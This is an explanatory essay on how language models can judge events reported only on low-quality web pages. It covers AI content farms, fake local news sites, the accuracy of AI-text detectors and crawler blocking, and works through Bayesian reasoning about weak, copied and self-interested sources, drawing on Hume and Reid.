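# How language models should calibrate beliefs about events reported only in low-quality web text

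## What is the problem, and what kinds of web page cause it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People ask chatbots about the news, often minor news, such as whether a start-up has raised money, a county official has resigned, or a company has released a product. The only web pages that mention many of these events are press releases, copied articles, or pages that another language model may have written. Low-quality web text here means pages like these, which have had little or no editorial checking. The problem is how confident a model should be that such an event took place, and how to get it to state that confidence.

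A language model can learn of an event from its training text or from documents that the software around it fetches, usually by web search, and places in the prompt, which is called retrieval. In both cases, the model has only text as evidence that the event happened. The training text runs up to a date called the training cutoff and contains little or nothing about the world after that date. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit this text, leaving a blend of many documents, mostly without a record of which document contained what. The model can't use memory to distinguish an event from the month after the cutoff from one that someone made up this morning, because neither left a trace in training. Retrieval gives the model the words of a page to work from, but a page about an invented resignation can match a page about a real one word for word. A reporter could telephone the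 county clerk to check, but a model can usually only search for more pages.

Models can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means treating an event that did not happen as real. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, a blog post, recounts how that AI-generated site made up a story about a company that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. The story fooled a number of human readers, and a chatbot that repeated it as fact would be making the same error. False rejection means treating an event that did happen as unreal, fictional or a hoax, as some chatbots did in January 2026 when they denied that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A model could avoid false rejection by believing every page it reads, or false acceptance by doubting every page, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

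### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. If it gives each of 100 claims a confidence of 70%, about 70 of them should be true.

The most common summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that were true, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

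$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $a_b$ is the share of claims in the bin that were true, and $c_b$ is their average confidence. A score of 0 is perfect. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the claims rank by confidence, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged.

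The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of funding announcements on little-known sites are true. A model that assigns each one a probability of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on the true ones and 0.9² = 0.81 on the false ones, for an average of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Assigning 0.6 instead gives 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest average possible if every claim gets the same probability.

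A model that assigns 0.6 to every claim has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't help the reader judge which announcements are more likely to be true. Suppose the class splits into two equal halves, with 90% of claims true in one half and 30% in the other. A model that can recognise the halves and assigns 0.9 and 0.3 lowers the Brier score to 0.15 and raises the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.81. This improvement depends on differences between pages, so it matters how the pages are produced.

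### How the pages come about

The clearest case is a press release, in which a company writes about itself and pays a distribution service to send the text to many sites, many of which post it unchanged. In paid placement, the client buys what looks like an ordinary article. The writer of either kind of text generally knows whether the event happened but has a reason to exaggerate it.

Content farms are different because nobody involved needs to know anything about the subject. Their owners publish large numbers of cheap pages to collect advertising money or search traffic. They often use a domain name that a previous owner let lapse, because old links to it still help it in search results. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) examined 2,470 mostly machine-written sites that turned up in Bing searches. Of these, 1,669 had existed in some form before 2023, and about a third of those had been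 dormant; 326 had looked unused or parked, and another 229 had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, Knibbs, who writes for WIRED, traced more than 2,000 revived sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily, to one entrepreneur in Serbia. InvestigateWest reported in *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism* that a website using the name of the Ashland Daily Tidings kept publishing after the Oregon newspaper closed in 2023. A familiar name or a long-established address is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. Domains still in use by their owners can also mislead. 404 Media found machine-made spam on neglected sites within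 the domains of large organisations, including a recommendation for a Missouri salon, "Lashes by Lexi", that does not exist, although a "Lexi's Lashes" does.

One owner can run many of these sites. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared an advertising account and together held over 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Researchers cited in Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) tied more than 200 sites to one group, which had left its prompts readable in the pages' code.

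Another kind of page is a machine rewrite of someone else's article, often under an invented byline. After Miami New Times broke the news of a probe into a deadly police raid, the site Hoodline ran a machine-written version by "Ethan", who does not exist (Miami New Times, *Robo-Reporting*). The journalism institute Poynter found over 70 articles on one local news network with material from at least 29 outlets and 53 journalists, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). A rewrite is as accurate as the original, except where the rewriting introduces errors. But a site in the same style can also publish falsehoods, as one in British Columbia did about a Vancouver politician (Vescera, 2026, *Inside a Surrey 'local news' site run by AI*).

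### The South Florida Standard

In early 2026, the South Florida Standard was publishing AI-recycled news under the names of journalists who did not exist. AI had produced their faces and biographies, including that of the editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, described as a bilingual mother of two born and raised in Hialeah. The site published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. The articles were recycled from real outlets, with much of the text apparently coming from the website Florida Politics. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026) traces the site to its owner. Casey Frechette, a journalism professor, compared the site's code with that of two similar sites, in Charleston and San Francisco, and concluded that one operator ran all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps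 clients make unwelcome search results harder to find.

The firm's founder, Drew Chapin, who had pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors, acknowledged responsibility for the site and called it an experiment. He said he had set up 17 such sites, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, and showed a reporter how to create a complete outlet in 15 minutes with a $10 domain name and a brief prompt. He said the experiment did not work very well because search engines could tell his sites from real newspapers.

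This case is hard for any rule that judges a page as a whole. The recycled articles described events that real reporters had covered, such as a breakdown in the Florida Legislature's budget talks. The staff pages were fictional and may have served a purpose, since at least nine "reporters" across the three sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The site's administrators called any such match a coincidence. A model that concluded from the fake byline that the budget dispute was also fake would make a false rejection. If it instead believed the staff page, it might tell someone that a person with a fraud conviction works as a motoring journalist, which would be a false acceptance.

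The reporting on the case also shows how easily a reprint can be mistaken for original reporting. The Florida Trib investigated the case with the podcast Question Everything, and WLRN republished the article under a free licence with a note saying so. The Contrarian's opinion piece *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* then credited the discovery to "public radio stations WLRN and WUWF". A reader of that sentence would wrongly count both stations as having investigated the case.

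### The news site tied to a public relations firm

The Wire by Acutus went online on December 29, 2025, and, unlike most content farms, asked people for interviews. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" who wanted written answers for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston could find no such reporter. He did find a form with suggested questions for an "AI interviewer" and a button that generated a draft, both in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, marked 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. An automated review raised objections to each draft, and the median time between settling the first objection and settling the last was 44 seconds. The site published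 42 articles while the review's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

The evidence for who was behind the site varies in strength. The code is hard to explain away. The link to the firm Novus Public Affairs is circumstantial but fairly good. Its president, Patrick Hynes, had written or retweeted two of the four Twitter posts that linked to the site, was quoted in one article, and had clients whose positions the site favoured. Finally, Johnston infers from client lists and shared talking points that a political fund backed mainly by OpenAI's president and an OpenAI investor was paying for the site through a consulting firm, but he presents this with an "if". OpenAI and the fund both distanced themselves, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, and the site stopped publishing.

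Hardly anyone read Acutus, but human readers may not have been its main audience. The site's files gave broad permissions to AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and one file described the site to language models as "independent journalism". Any publisher could reuse its articles for free. Some of what it published was new and genuine. For example, Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, had answered its questions about hiring, so a model that dismissed the whole site as fabrication would be wrong about him.

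### How much of the web is machine-written

NewsGuard, a company that vets news sources, tracks more than 3,700 AI-generated spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today. This list includes only sites that someone has noticed. Broader estimates come from running an AI-text detector on a sample of pages, usually from Common Crawl, a public web archive that model developers also use for training.

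These estimates range from a tenth to a half, largely because the researchers counted different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 2019 to August 2026, and corrected the totals for detector error. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English pages per crawl and reported the share its detector flagged. He and Govindan classified whole sites from 15 pages each. The firm Graphite looked only at new articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covered 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers.

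| Source | What was counted | Share machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10%, written or substantially edited by AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24%, generated or edited |
| He and Govindan | Sites archived January–July 2026 | 20.9%, mostly machine-written |
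| Axios, on Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | Around half, mainly machine-written |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1%, wholly or partly |

Old pages explain much of the spread, since ChatGPT cannot have written a page from 2015, but they don't explain all of it. Visokay and colleagues put the share among English-only pages at 32.8%, about three times Pew's 10% for English pages from the same archive, though both teams used Pangram's open model. Pew did not correct for machine text that the detector missed, but the model catches about 72% of fully machine-written English text in tests, so a correction would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from where each team set the threshold and which pages it included. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of main text. The rise is not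 in dispute. In the corrected series, the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

For minor events, the average share of machine-written pages matters less than how that share varies across sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped domains into tiers by how well linked they are from other sites. Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked tier and 27.5% in the least-linked tier, which is made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was 5.8% on .gov domains and 29.5% on .com domains. Search engines do not seem to filter much of this text out. In 2025, He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing, and for 44% of them at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly machine-written site. These sites ranked almost as high as the others.

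### How far to trust a detector

All these numbers depend on detectors, which work much better on large collections than on the single page a model may have retrieved. Binoculars, an open detector that scores how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, reached an AUROC of 0.983 on He and Govindan's test pages. When they judged each site from one page, the method missed up to about 15% of the machine-written sites; with 15 pages per site, it missed about 1.5%. In their base-rate example, 5% of sites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if the detector misses nothing, it flags about 5 machine-written sites and 1 other site in every hundred, so about a sixth of the sites it flags are false positives.

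Detectors' error rates on benchmarks do not carry over well to the live web. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's open model to flag 1% of human-written text in a benchmark. On pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online was machine-written, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, apparently because of site templates. In languages other than English, it caught only 36% of machine-written test passages. Detectors can also miss text from new models. He and Govindan made test sites with nine models released in 2026, and their Binoculars-based method detected none of the sites made with several of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

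Pangram's paid detector does far better. It sorted all 1,320 pages correctly in He and Govindan's comparison, and it flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages for Visokay and colleagues. Checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, against about $300 with Binoculars. The methodology in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that the paid and free versions agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages. Most pages are human-written, though, and two detectors will agree on those fairly easily. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

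Even a flawless detector would show only whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram, checked newspaper articles and found unsupported claims in 41% of those the detector had labelled AI-generated, about eight times the rate in those it had labelled human. This is a good reason to doubt the details of such an article, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an event it describes, such as a council meeting, took place.

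### Why a real event may appear only on such pages

Careful outlets don't cover everything that happens, and in many places they no longer could, so a model can't treat their silence as a sign that an event was invented. The Contrarian cites figures from Northwestern University's Medill school showing that by 2025 the United States had lost 3,500 newspapers in two decades, and that 213 counties had no local news outlet and another 1,524 had only one. Some surviving papers use AI themselves. Russell and colleagues flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the figure was 31%. A real event in a small town may well appear online only in text that a detector would flag.

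When a small firm appoints a finance chief or raises a modest sum, its own announcement may be the only original report, and every later mention derives from it. Coverage can also be sparse because an event is recent. In the first hours after an arrest or a resignation, the web may hold one short report and many automatic rewrites, so a model that searches then will find few sources for something that every major newspaper will report the next day.

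Crawler blocking adds to the problem because it can keep good reporting out of a model's reach. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that asks named crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable with those it considers purveyors of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Publishers' motives are largely commercial. A Telegraph executive quoted in Press Gazette told BuzzStream, a firm that had analysed robots.txt files, that publishers block AI crawlers because there is "almost no value exchange".

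Some crawlers gather text for training, and blocking those reduces what a future model learns. Others fetch pages to answer a question, and blocking those hides the reporting from a model that is searching at that moment. FT Strategies, a consultancy, read the files of 70 large publishers in July 2026 and found that 57 fully blocked at least one AI crawler, with 39 blocking OpenAI's training crawler and 16 its search crawler. In the ongoing survey of 504 publishers in IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 38.1% block the same training crawler and 20.0% the search crawler, while about half of the sites block no AI crawler at all. Blocking of retrieval crawlers is more common among the biggest sites. Search Engine Journal reported an analysis of 100 top US and British news sites in which 71% blocked at least one. IPTC also found that 41.3% of publishers refuse Common Crawl, so the samples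 used to estimate how much web text is machine-written probably over-represent sites that allow crawlers. Those samples therefore give a somewhat skewed picture of the web, though perhaps a fair one of what reaches a model.

A robots.txt file is a request to web crawlers, and it doesn't cover articles that publishers supply privately. FT Strategies lists publishers with AI licensing deals, including the Associated Press and the Financial Times, whose articles may reach a model through a feed regardless of their robots.txt rules. Two chatbots given the same question on the same day can therefore have access to quite different reporting. When a search returns only a press release and three copies of it, there may be no newspaper story because nothing happened or because no reporter was there, or the story may exist but be blocked. The search results alone usually don't show which.

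## How far should a weak report change a belief?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether one company has bought another, and a search finds only a short article on a little-known site. The article should raise the model's belief in the takeover somewhat, and probability theory gives a way to work out how far. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

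$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reports if true})}{P(\text{reports if false})}$$

The prior odds are the odds before the reports arrive, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The equation is Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability.

In the example, analysts have talked about the takeover, but most such talk comes to nothing, so the prior is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The site would report the takeover with probability 0.6 if it had happened and 0.1 if it hadn't. (These numbers are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 19 and the probability to 24%. The takeover is now nearly five times as probable as before the report, but the report is still about three times as likely to be false as true.

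The size of the update depends only on the ratio between the probability of the report if the deal is real and its probability if the deal is not. A less thorough site that would report the deal with probability 0.06 if true and 0.01 if false therefore also gives 24%. A site that repeats every rumour would report the deal in either case, so its report changes nothing. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, gives the example of a meteorologist friend who always predicts rain. She is right on every wet day, but her forecast gives no information about tomorrow's weather because she would predict rain either way.

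A confident tone should strengthen belief in a report only if true reports have it more often than false ones. A language model can write a false story as fluently as a true one, so tone should count for little on pages that a machine may have written.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that the site would publish this particular falsehood, which can be very small. Suppose nobody had been discussing the deal, there are 10,000 possible pairs of buyer and target, and the prior for this pair is 1 in 10,000. A site that invents one takeover and picks the pair at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming this one. If the site has a 0.6 chance of reporting a real deal, the likelihood ratio is 6,000 and the posterior is about 38%. One weak report can therefore justify some belief in a detailed claim, even if its prior was tiny.

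People who make things up rarely choose at random, though. David Hume observed in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748; 1910 edition) that in country towns, two young people of equal rank need only meet twice before the whole neighbourhood says they are getting married. Someone inventing a takeover will likewise choose companies that readers already expect to merge. If there are only 100 such pairs, the likelihood ratio falls from 6,000 to 60.

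### Copies and independent reports

Reports are independent when their authors gathered the information separately. More exactly, once we know whether the deal happened, seeing one report doesn't change the probability of another. The likelihood ratios of independent reports can be multiplied. Three such reports from sites like the one in the example have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which raises the 5% prior to 92%. If two of the three sites copied the first, they would have done so whether or not the story was true, so belief stays at 24%.

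A reader usually doesn't know whether the three pages are copies of one story or separate reports. If there is a 50% chance that they are one story, the probability that the deal happened is about 30%. The probability of seeing all three pages is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.408 if the deal happened and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0505 if it didn't, a ratio of only about 8. Three sites are much less likely to report the same deal separately than to carry one story and two automatic copies, so seeing all three pages raises the chance of copying from 50% to about 91%. Averaging 24% and 92% gives 58%, which is too high because it leaves the chance of copying at 50%.

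Even a small chance of copying matters a good deal:

| Chance, beforehand, that all three pages are one story | Belief in the takeover |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 24% |

More pages don't solve the problem. With a 50% chance of copying, two matching pages justify about 31% confidence, three justify 30%, and ten justify 24%, because ten matching pages are nearly certain to be copies. A reader who counts pages would become more confident as the pages became less likely to be independent.

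The figure of 24% for three copies applies when the copying is automatic. A copier who chooses stories with some care adds a little evidence. If each of the two copying sites would pick up the story with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, belief rises from 24% to 33%. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, discuss a similar case, which they credit to a referee. Many people say that global warming is real because they all defer to the same expert. Their statements are not independent, but their number still seems to provide some evidence, and it does if people tend to pick good experts. Automatic rewriting by news sites involves little or no such choice.

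Vallinder and Olsson think people assume sources are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. They consider this assumption less plausible as a norm, since people who talk to one another become more and more dependent. Copying takes almost no effort on the web, so a model should assume that pages making the same claim are dependent unless they contain separate details, such as different interviews or documents.

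### Sources with something to gain

Now suppose the report comes from the company that claims to be buying. It wants publicity, so it would announce the deal with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.45 if it were not. The company is more likely than the weak site to report a real takeover, but its likelihood ratio is only 2, so its report raises the 5% prior to only about 10%.

A false-announcement probability of 0.45 fits a company with little to fear from lying. A listed company that would face prosecution for inventing a takeover might announce a false one with probability 0.01. Its announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of 90 and raise the prior to about 83%. Both companies have the same motive to lie, but the listed company faces a worse punishment if caught. Hume distrusts witnesses who have "an interest in what they affirm", and he gives more weight to those with a reputation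 to lose who describe public events, where someone would expose a lie. Discounting every press release equally would ignore these differences and discard the best evidence for many small corporate events.

The ratio can also differ between claims on the same page. A start-up that has raised money may be honest about having raised it but much less honest about the amount. A model can then be highly confident that the funding took place and less confident that the figure is right.

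### What silence shows

The absence of reputable coverage is also evidence. In the earlier example, belief was 24% after a single weak report. If reputable outlets would cover a real takeover of this size 80% of the time and report a false one 1% of the time, the probability of no coverage is 0.2 for a deal that happened and 0.99 for one that didn't. The ratio is about 0.2, which lowers the belief to 6%. If the companies are so small that reputable outlets would cover a real deal only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.99, and belief stays near 22%.

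How far missing coverage should lower belief depends on whether the model would have seen that coverage. If publishers' crawler rules hide half of all such stories from the model's search tool, the 80% becomes 40% and the 1% becomes 0.5%. Belief then falls from 24% to 16% instead of 6%. An hour after an announcement, when newspapers have had no time to write, belief should hardly fall at all. If ten newspapers would all have taken the story from one news agency, its absence from all ten is little more evidence than its absence from the agency.

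A lack of debunking is even weaker evidence. Hume describes how the false prophet Alexander began his career in Paphlagonia, a remote region where, by Hume's account, people were ignorant enough to believe him. Educated people, Hume says, generally laugh at such a fraud without collecting the facts that would refute it. He adds that the learned ignore new religions at first, and by the time they want to expose a fraud, the witnesses and records are gone. Similarly, a fabricated story about a minor official may go unchallenged because no fact-checker thought it worth investigating.

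### Hume on improbable reports

Hume's essay on miracles argues that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event. In terms of probability, this means comparing two ways the report could have come about. For the takeover, the chance that the deal happened and the site reported it is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The chance that it didn't happen and the site reported it anyway is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The second is about three times as large, so the report is more likely false than true.

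Hume describes weighing evidence as subtracting the weaker side from the stronger, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies. Both methods imply that the same witness deserves less belief when the story is less probable. Hume illustrates this with a Roman saying that one would not believe such a story even from Cato.

Hume accepts that testimony can overcome a low prior. He imagines that writers in all languages agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers from every country bring back the same tradition without variation. He thinks philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain and look for its cause. But he would reject a report by every historian of England that Queen Elizabeth died, was buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three years. Unlike a resurrection, the darkness has some analogy with known processes of decay in nature.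 The evidence also differs, since one court could stage a death, but it is hard to see how writers all over the world could separately invent the same eight days of darkness.

Hume's standard for miracles is much too strict for most news, and a model that treats every surprising event as a miracle will reject some true reports. Hume notes that the sudden death of a healthy man is unusual but not a miracle, because people have often seen it happen. The capture of a president by foreign troops is also rare, but it breaks no law of nature, and a few independent reports should make it probable.

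### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

In the example so far, the site's reliability was known. A reader of an unfamiliar site has to judge the claim and the site together, and the claim itself is some evidence about the site.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a simple way to do this. They wrote about scientific instruments, but the mathematics works for witnesses too. A source is either fully reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or it is a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The reader doesn't know which. Let $h$ be the prior probability of the claim, $r$ the probability that the source is reliable, and $a$ the probability that a randomiser makes a positive report. If the claim is true, a positive report has probability $r + (1-r)a$. If it is false, only a randomiser would make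 one, so the probability is $(1-r)a$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief in the claim and the new trust in the source:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,[\,r + (1-r)a\,]}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 0.2$, the probabilities of a report are 0.6 and 0.1, the same as for the weak site. After the site reports the takeover, belief in the deal rises from 5% to 24%, while trust in the site falls from 50% to 20%. Trust falls because a reliable site would report such a deal only 5% of the time, whereas a randomiser would report one 20% of the time. If the prior for the deal had been 50%, the same report would have raised trust to 71%. A report raises trust when $h$ is greater than $a$ and lowers it when $h$ is smaller.

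If three independent sites of this type all report the takeover, the probability of the takeover rises to 92%, and the probability that any one of the sites is reliable rises to about 77%. An implausible claim is therefore only provisional evidence against its source, and a model should be ready to reverse that judgement if independent sources confirm the claim.

Bovens and Hartmann show that a second report can raise belief more if it comes from the same source than if it comes from a new one. In the example, a second report from a new site of the same type lifts belief from 24% to 65%, while one from the original site lifts it to 58%. But if the initial chance of reliability is only 20%, two reports from the same site give 28%, and reports from two sites give 21%. Consistent answers from one source make it less likely that it is answering at random, and with very doubtful sources this gain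 outweighs the benefit of independence. The result applies only when the source checks the facts afresh each time, which a site that reposts its own article hasn't done.

They also find that a second positive report can sometimes lower belief. Suppose a site reports that the target's board held an emergency meeting, and then that the buyer has hired bankers. Both events would be somewhat more likely if a takeover were under way. But the second story can make a takeover seem less likely if the site was probably unreliable to start with, unreliable sites often publish such stories, and both events are uncommon even when a takeover is real. In that case, the second story mainly suggests that the site publishes stories whether or not they are true.

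Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that if every source is either perfectly reliable or random, a source that contradicts itself must be random, so its reports carry no weight and belief returns to the prior. This result is awkward because it treats a newspaper that prints an honest correction as a random source.

Olsson and Staffan Angere avoid this problem by allowing every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. The reader spreads belief over these degrees, and a report's likelihood ratio is $M/(1-M)$, where $M$ is the average reliability under that spread. Suppose $M$ starts at two thirds, with more weight on the higher degrees (a density of $2x$ at reliability $x$). The takeover report then has a ratio of 2 and raises belief in the takeover from 5% to about 10%, while $M$ falls from 0.67 to 0.52. If the same source then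 makes an equally improbable claim about something else, belief in that claim rises only from 5% to about 5.5%.

This approach also fits the web poorly. As Vallinder and Olsson present it, a source is as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as to say "no" when the answer is no. Websites don't work like that, because hardly any site publishes an article to say that a company was not taken over today. Olsson acknowledges that many medical tests also have different error rates for people with and without a disease. The plain odds formula suits news reports better because it uses separate probabilities for true and false claims.

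People seem to judge sources by what they say. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants to judge claims from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, such as that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is valium, or lots to drink. Participants gave more weight to claims from reliable speakers, and they lowered their opinion of a speaker who made an unexpected claim. Judging a source by content has one advantage over relying on labels, because a description of someone as an expert can be as misleading as the message. *Whom to trust?* notes this problem with self-proclaimed experts, and the staff pages of the South Florida Standard are another example.

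However, judging a source by whether it agrees with one's own beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who each received ten reports from one source and updated both their belief and their trust after every report. These readers were hardly more accurate than others who kept their trust fixed at about two thirds. They also failed to recognise consistent liars, even in Olsson's version, which allows for liars, because they started with some trust and so took consistent falsehoods for truths. Readers using Olsson's version recognised some liars when they knew how often claims of this type were true, but the gain in accuracy was limited. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither approach solves the problem of unknown reliability without a record of how past reports turned out.

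A language model whose beliefs are out of date will lower its trust in sites that accurately report what has changed. A surprising claim should therefore reduce the model's trust in a page much less when the claim concerns a period after the training cutoff.

### Does an unknown source deserve trust by default?

The simulated readers had to start with some level of trust, and philosophers have long disagreed about what that level should be. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on what other people say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces this view to Hume, who held that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Non-reductionists think a listener may believe what others say unless there is a reason not to.

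Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, gave the classic defence of default trust in his *Inquiry* of 1764 (included in *The Philosophy of Reid*). He describes two complementary natural tendencies. People are inclined to tell the truth, and even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. People are also inclined to believe what others tell them, which he calls the principle of credulity. If trust came from experience, he argues, it would be weakest in children and grow with age. Instead, children believe everything until someone deceives them, and experience then teaches them limits. Without this tendency to believe, he thinks, nobody could learn a language or much else.

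C. A. J. Coady revived the case for default trust in 1992. In a passage quoted in Diller's *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (2010), Coady says that "Jones told me" can be as good an answer to "How do you know?" as "I saw it" or "I remember it". He also argues that the reductionist's demand for evidence of a speaker's reliability is circular. To check whether Alice is reliable, we ask Bill, and to check Bill we ask Carly, until we run out of people or come back to Alice. Nobody has time to personally check more than a few of the facts of history or medicine.

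Some reductionists reply that a listener needs evidence only about the particular speaker and subject. If a friend claims to have a new puppy, for example, the listener can easily check by visiting. Critics answer that this demand is still too strong, since a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer. Reductionists object in turn that if trust is the default, a reader who knows nothing against a random blogger is entitled to believe whatever the blogger writes. Elizabeth Fricker has defended a compromise in which adults need positive reasons to trust a speaker but small children do not.

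Coady's argument is hard to reject for a language model, which cannot go and look at the puppy. Text is all it has, so if it needed evidence that did not come from anybody's words, it could never believe anything about the world. It has to start with some trust. The simulations by Merdes and colleagues support this conclusion. In Olsson's version, a reader who starts with an average trust of exactly one half gets a likelihood ratio of 1 from every report and so learns nothing.

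Reid's argument does not apply to every web page, though, because it depends on speakers who have beliefs and are naturally inclined to express them. The owner of a content farm may never have read its articles, and a program that generates a plausible resignation story from a template is not expressing anyone's belief. If the page is a rewrite, Reid's reason for trust may still apply to the reporter who wrote the original, which is one reason to check where a page's content came from. Reid also accepted that experience should limit trust, and that testimony becomes very strong when it comes from many disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded.

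Much of the dispute is about whether a listener may believe a report outright, which matters less when the model can state a probability. Trusting a report by default can then mean giving it a likelihood ratio modestly above 1. A ratio of 2 raises the probability of the random blogger's takeover story from 5% to about 10%, which is not a gullible response. The stranger's directions might start at 50%, since the hotel has to be somewhere nearby, and the same ratio raises them to 67%. Diller's version of Reid's view is similar, in that people act as if they followed a rule to accept what others assert, but they learn exceptions to it, and a separate process of criticism later removes false beliefs.

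### How far to trust the numbers

These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities that go into them, and for most web pages those are guesses. If the weak site's chance of publishing a false takeover story is 0.05 instead of 0.1, one report raises belief to 39%. If it is 0.2, the result is 14%. An error in this guess matters more when it affects several reports. With three independent reports, the same two guesses give 99% and 59%. A model that is unsure how often a class of sites publishes false stories should therefore be less confident when those sites agree than the simple calculation implies. If the false-report probability for all three sites is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, belief after three reports is 87%, not 92%, even though the average is still 0.1.

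A better way to estimate the numbers is to check a site's earlier reports against what happened. The resulting accuracy rate is a probability, not a likelihood ratio. If 24% of a site's takeover stories have turned out true, a typical new one should get about 24% straight away. The likelihood ratio is the odds after a report divided by the odds before it, so 24% accuracy on deals with a 5% prior gives a ratio of 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 again after starting from 24% would count the same evidence twice. Many weak sites are too new to have a record, so the estimate has to come from the records of similar sites.

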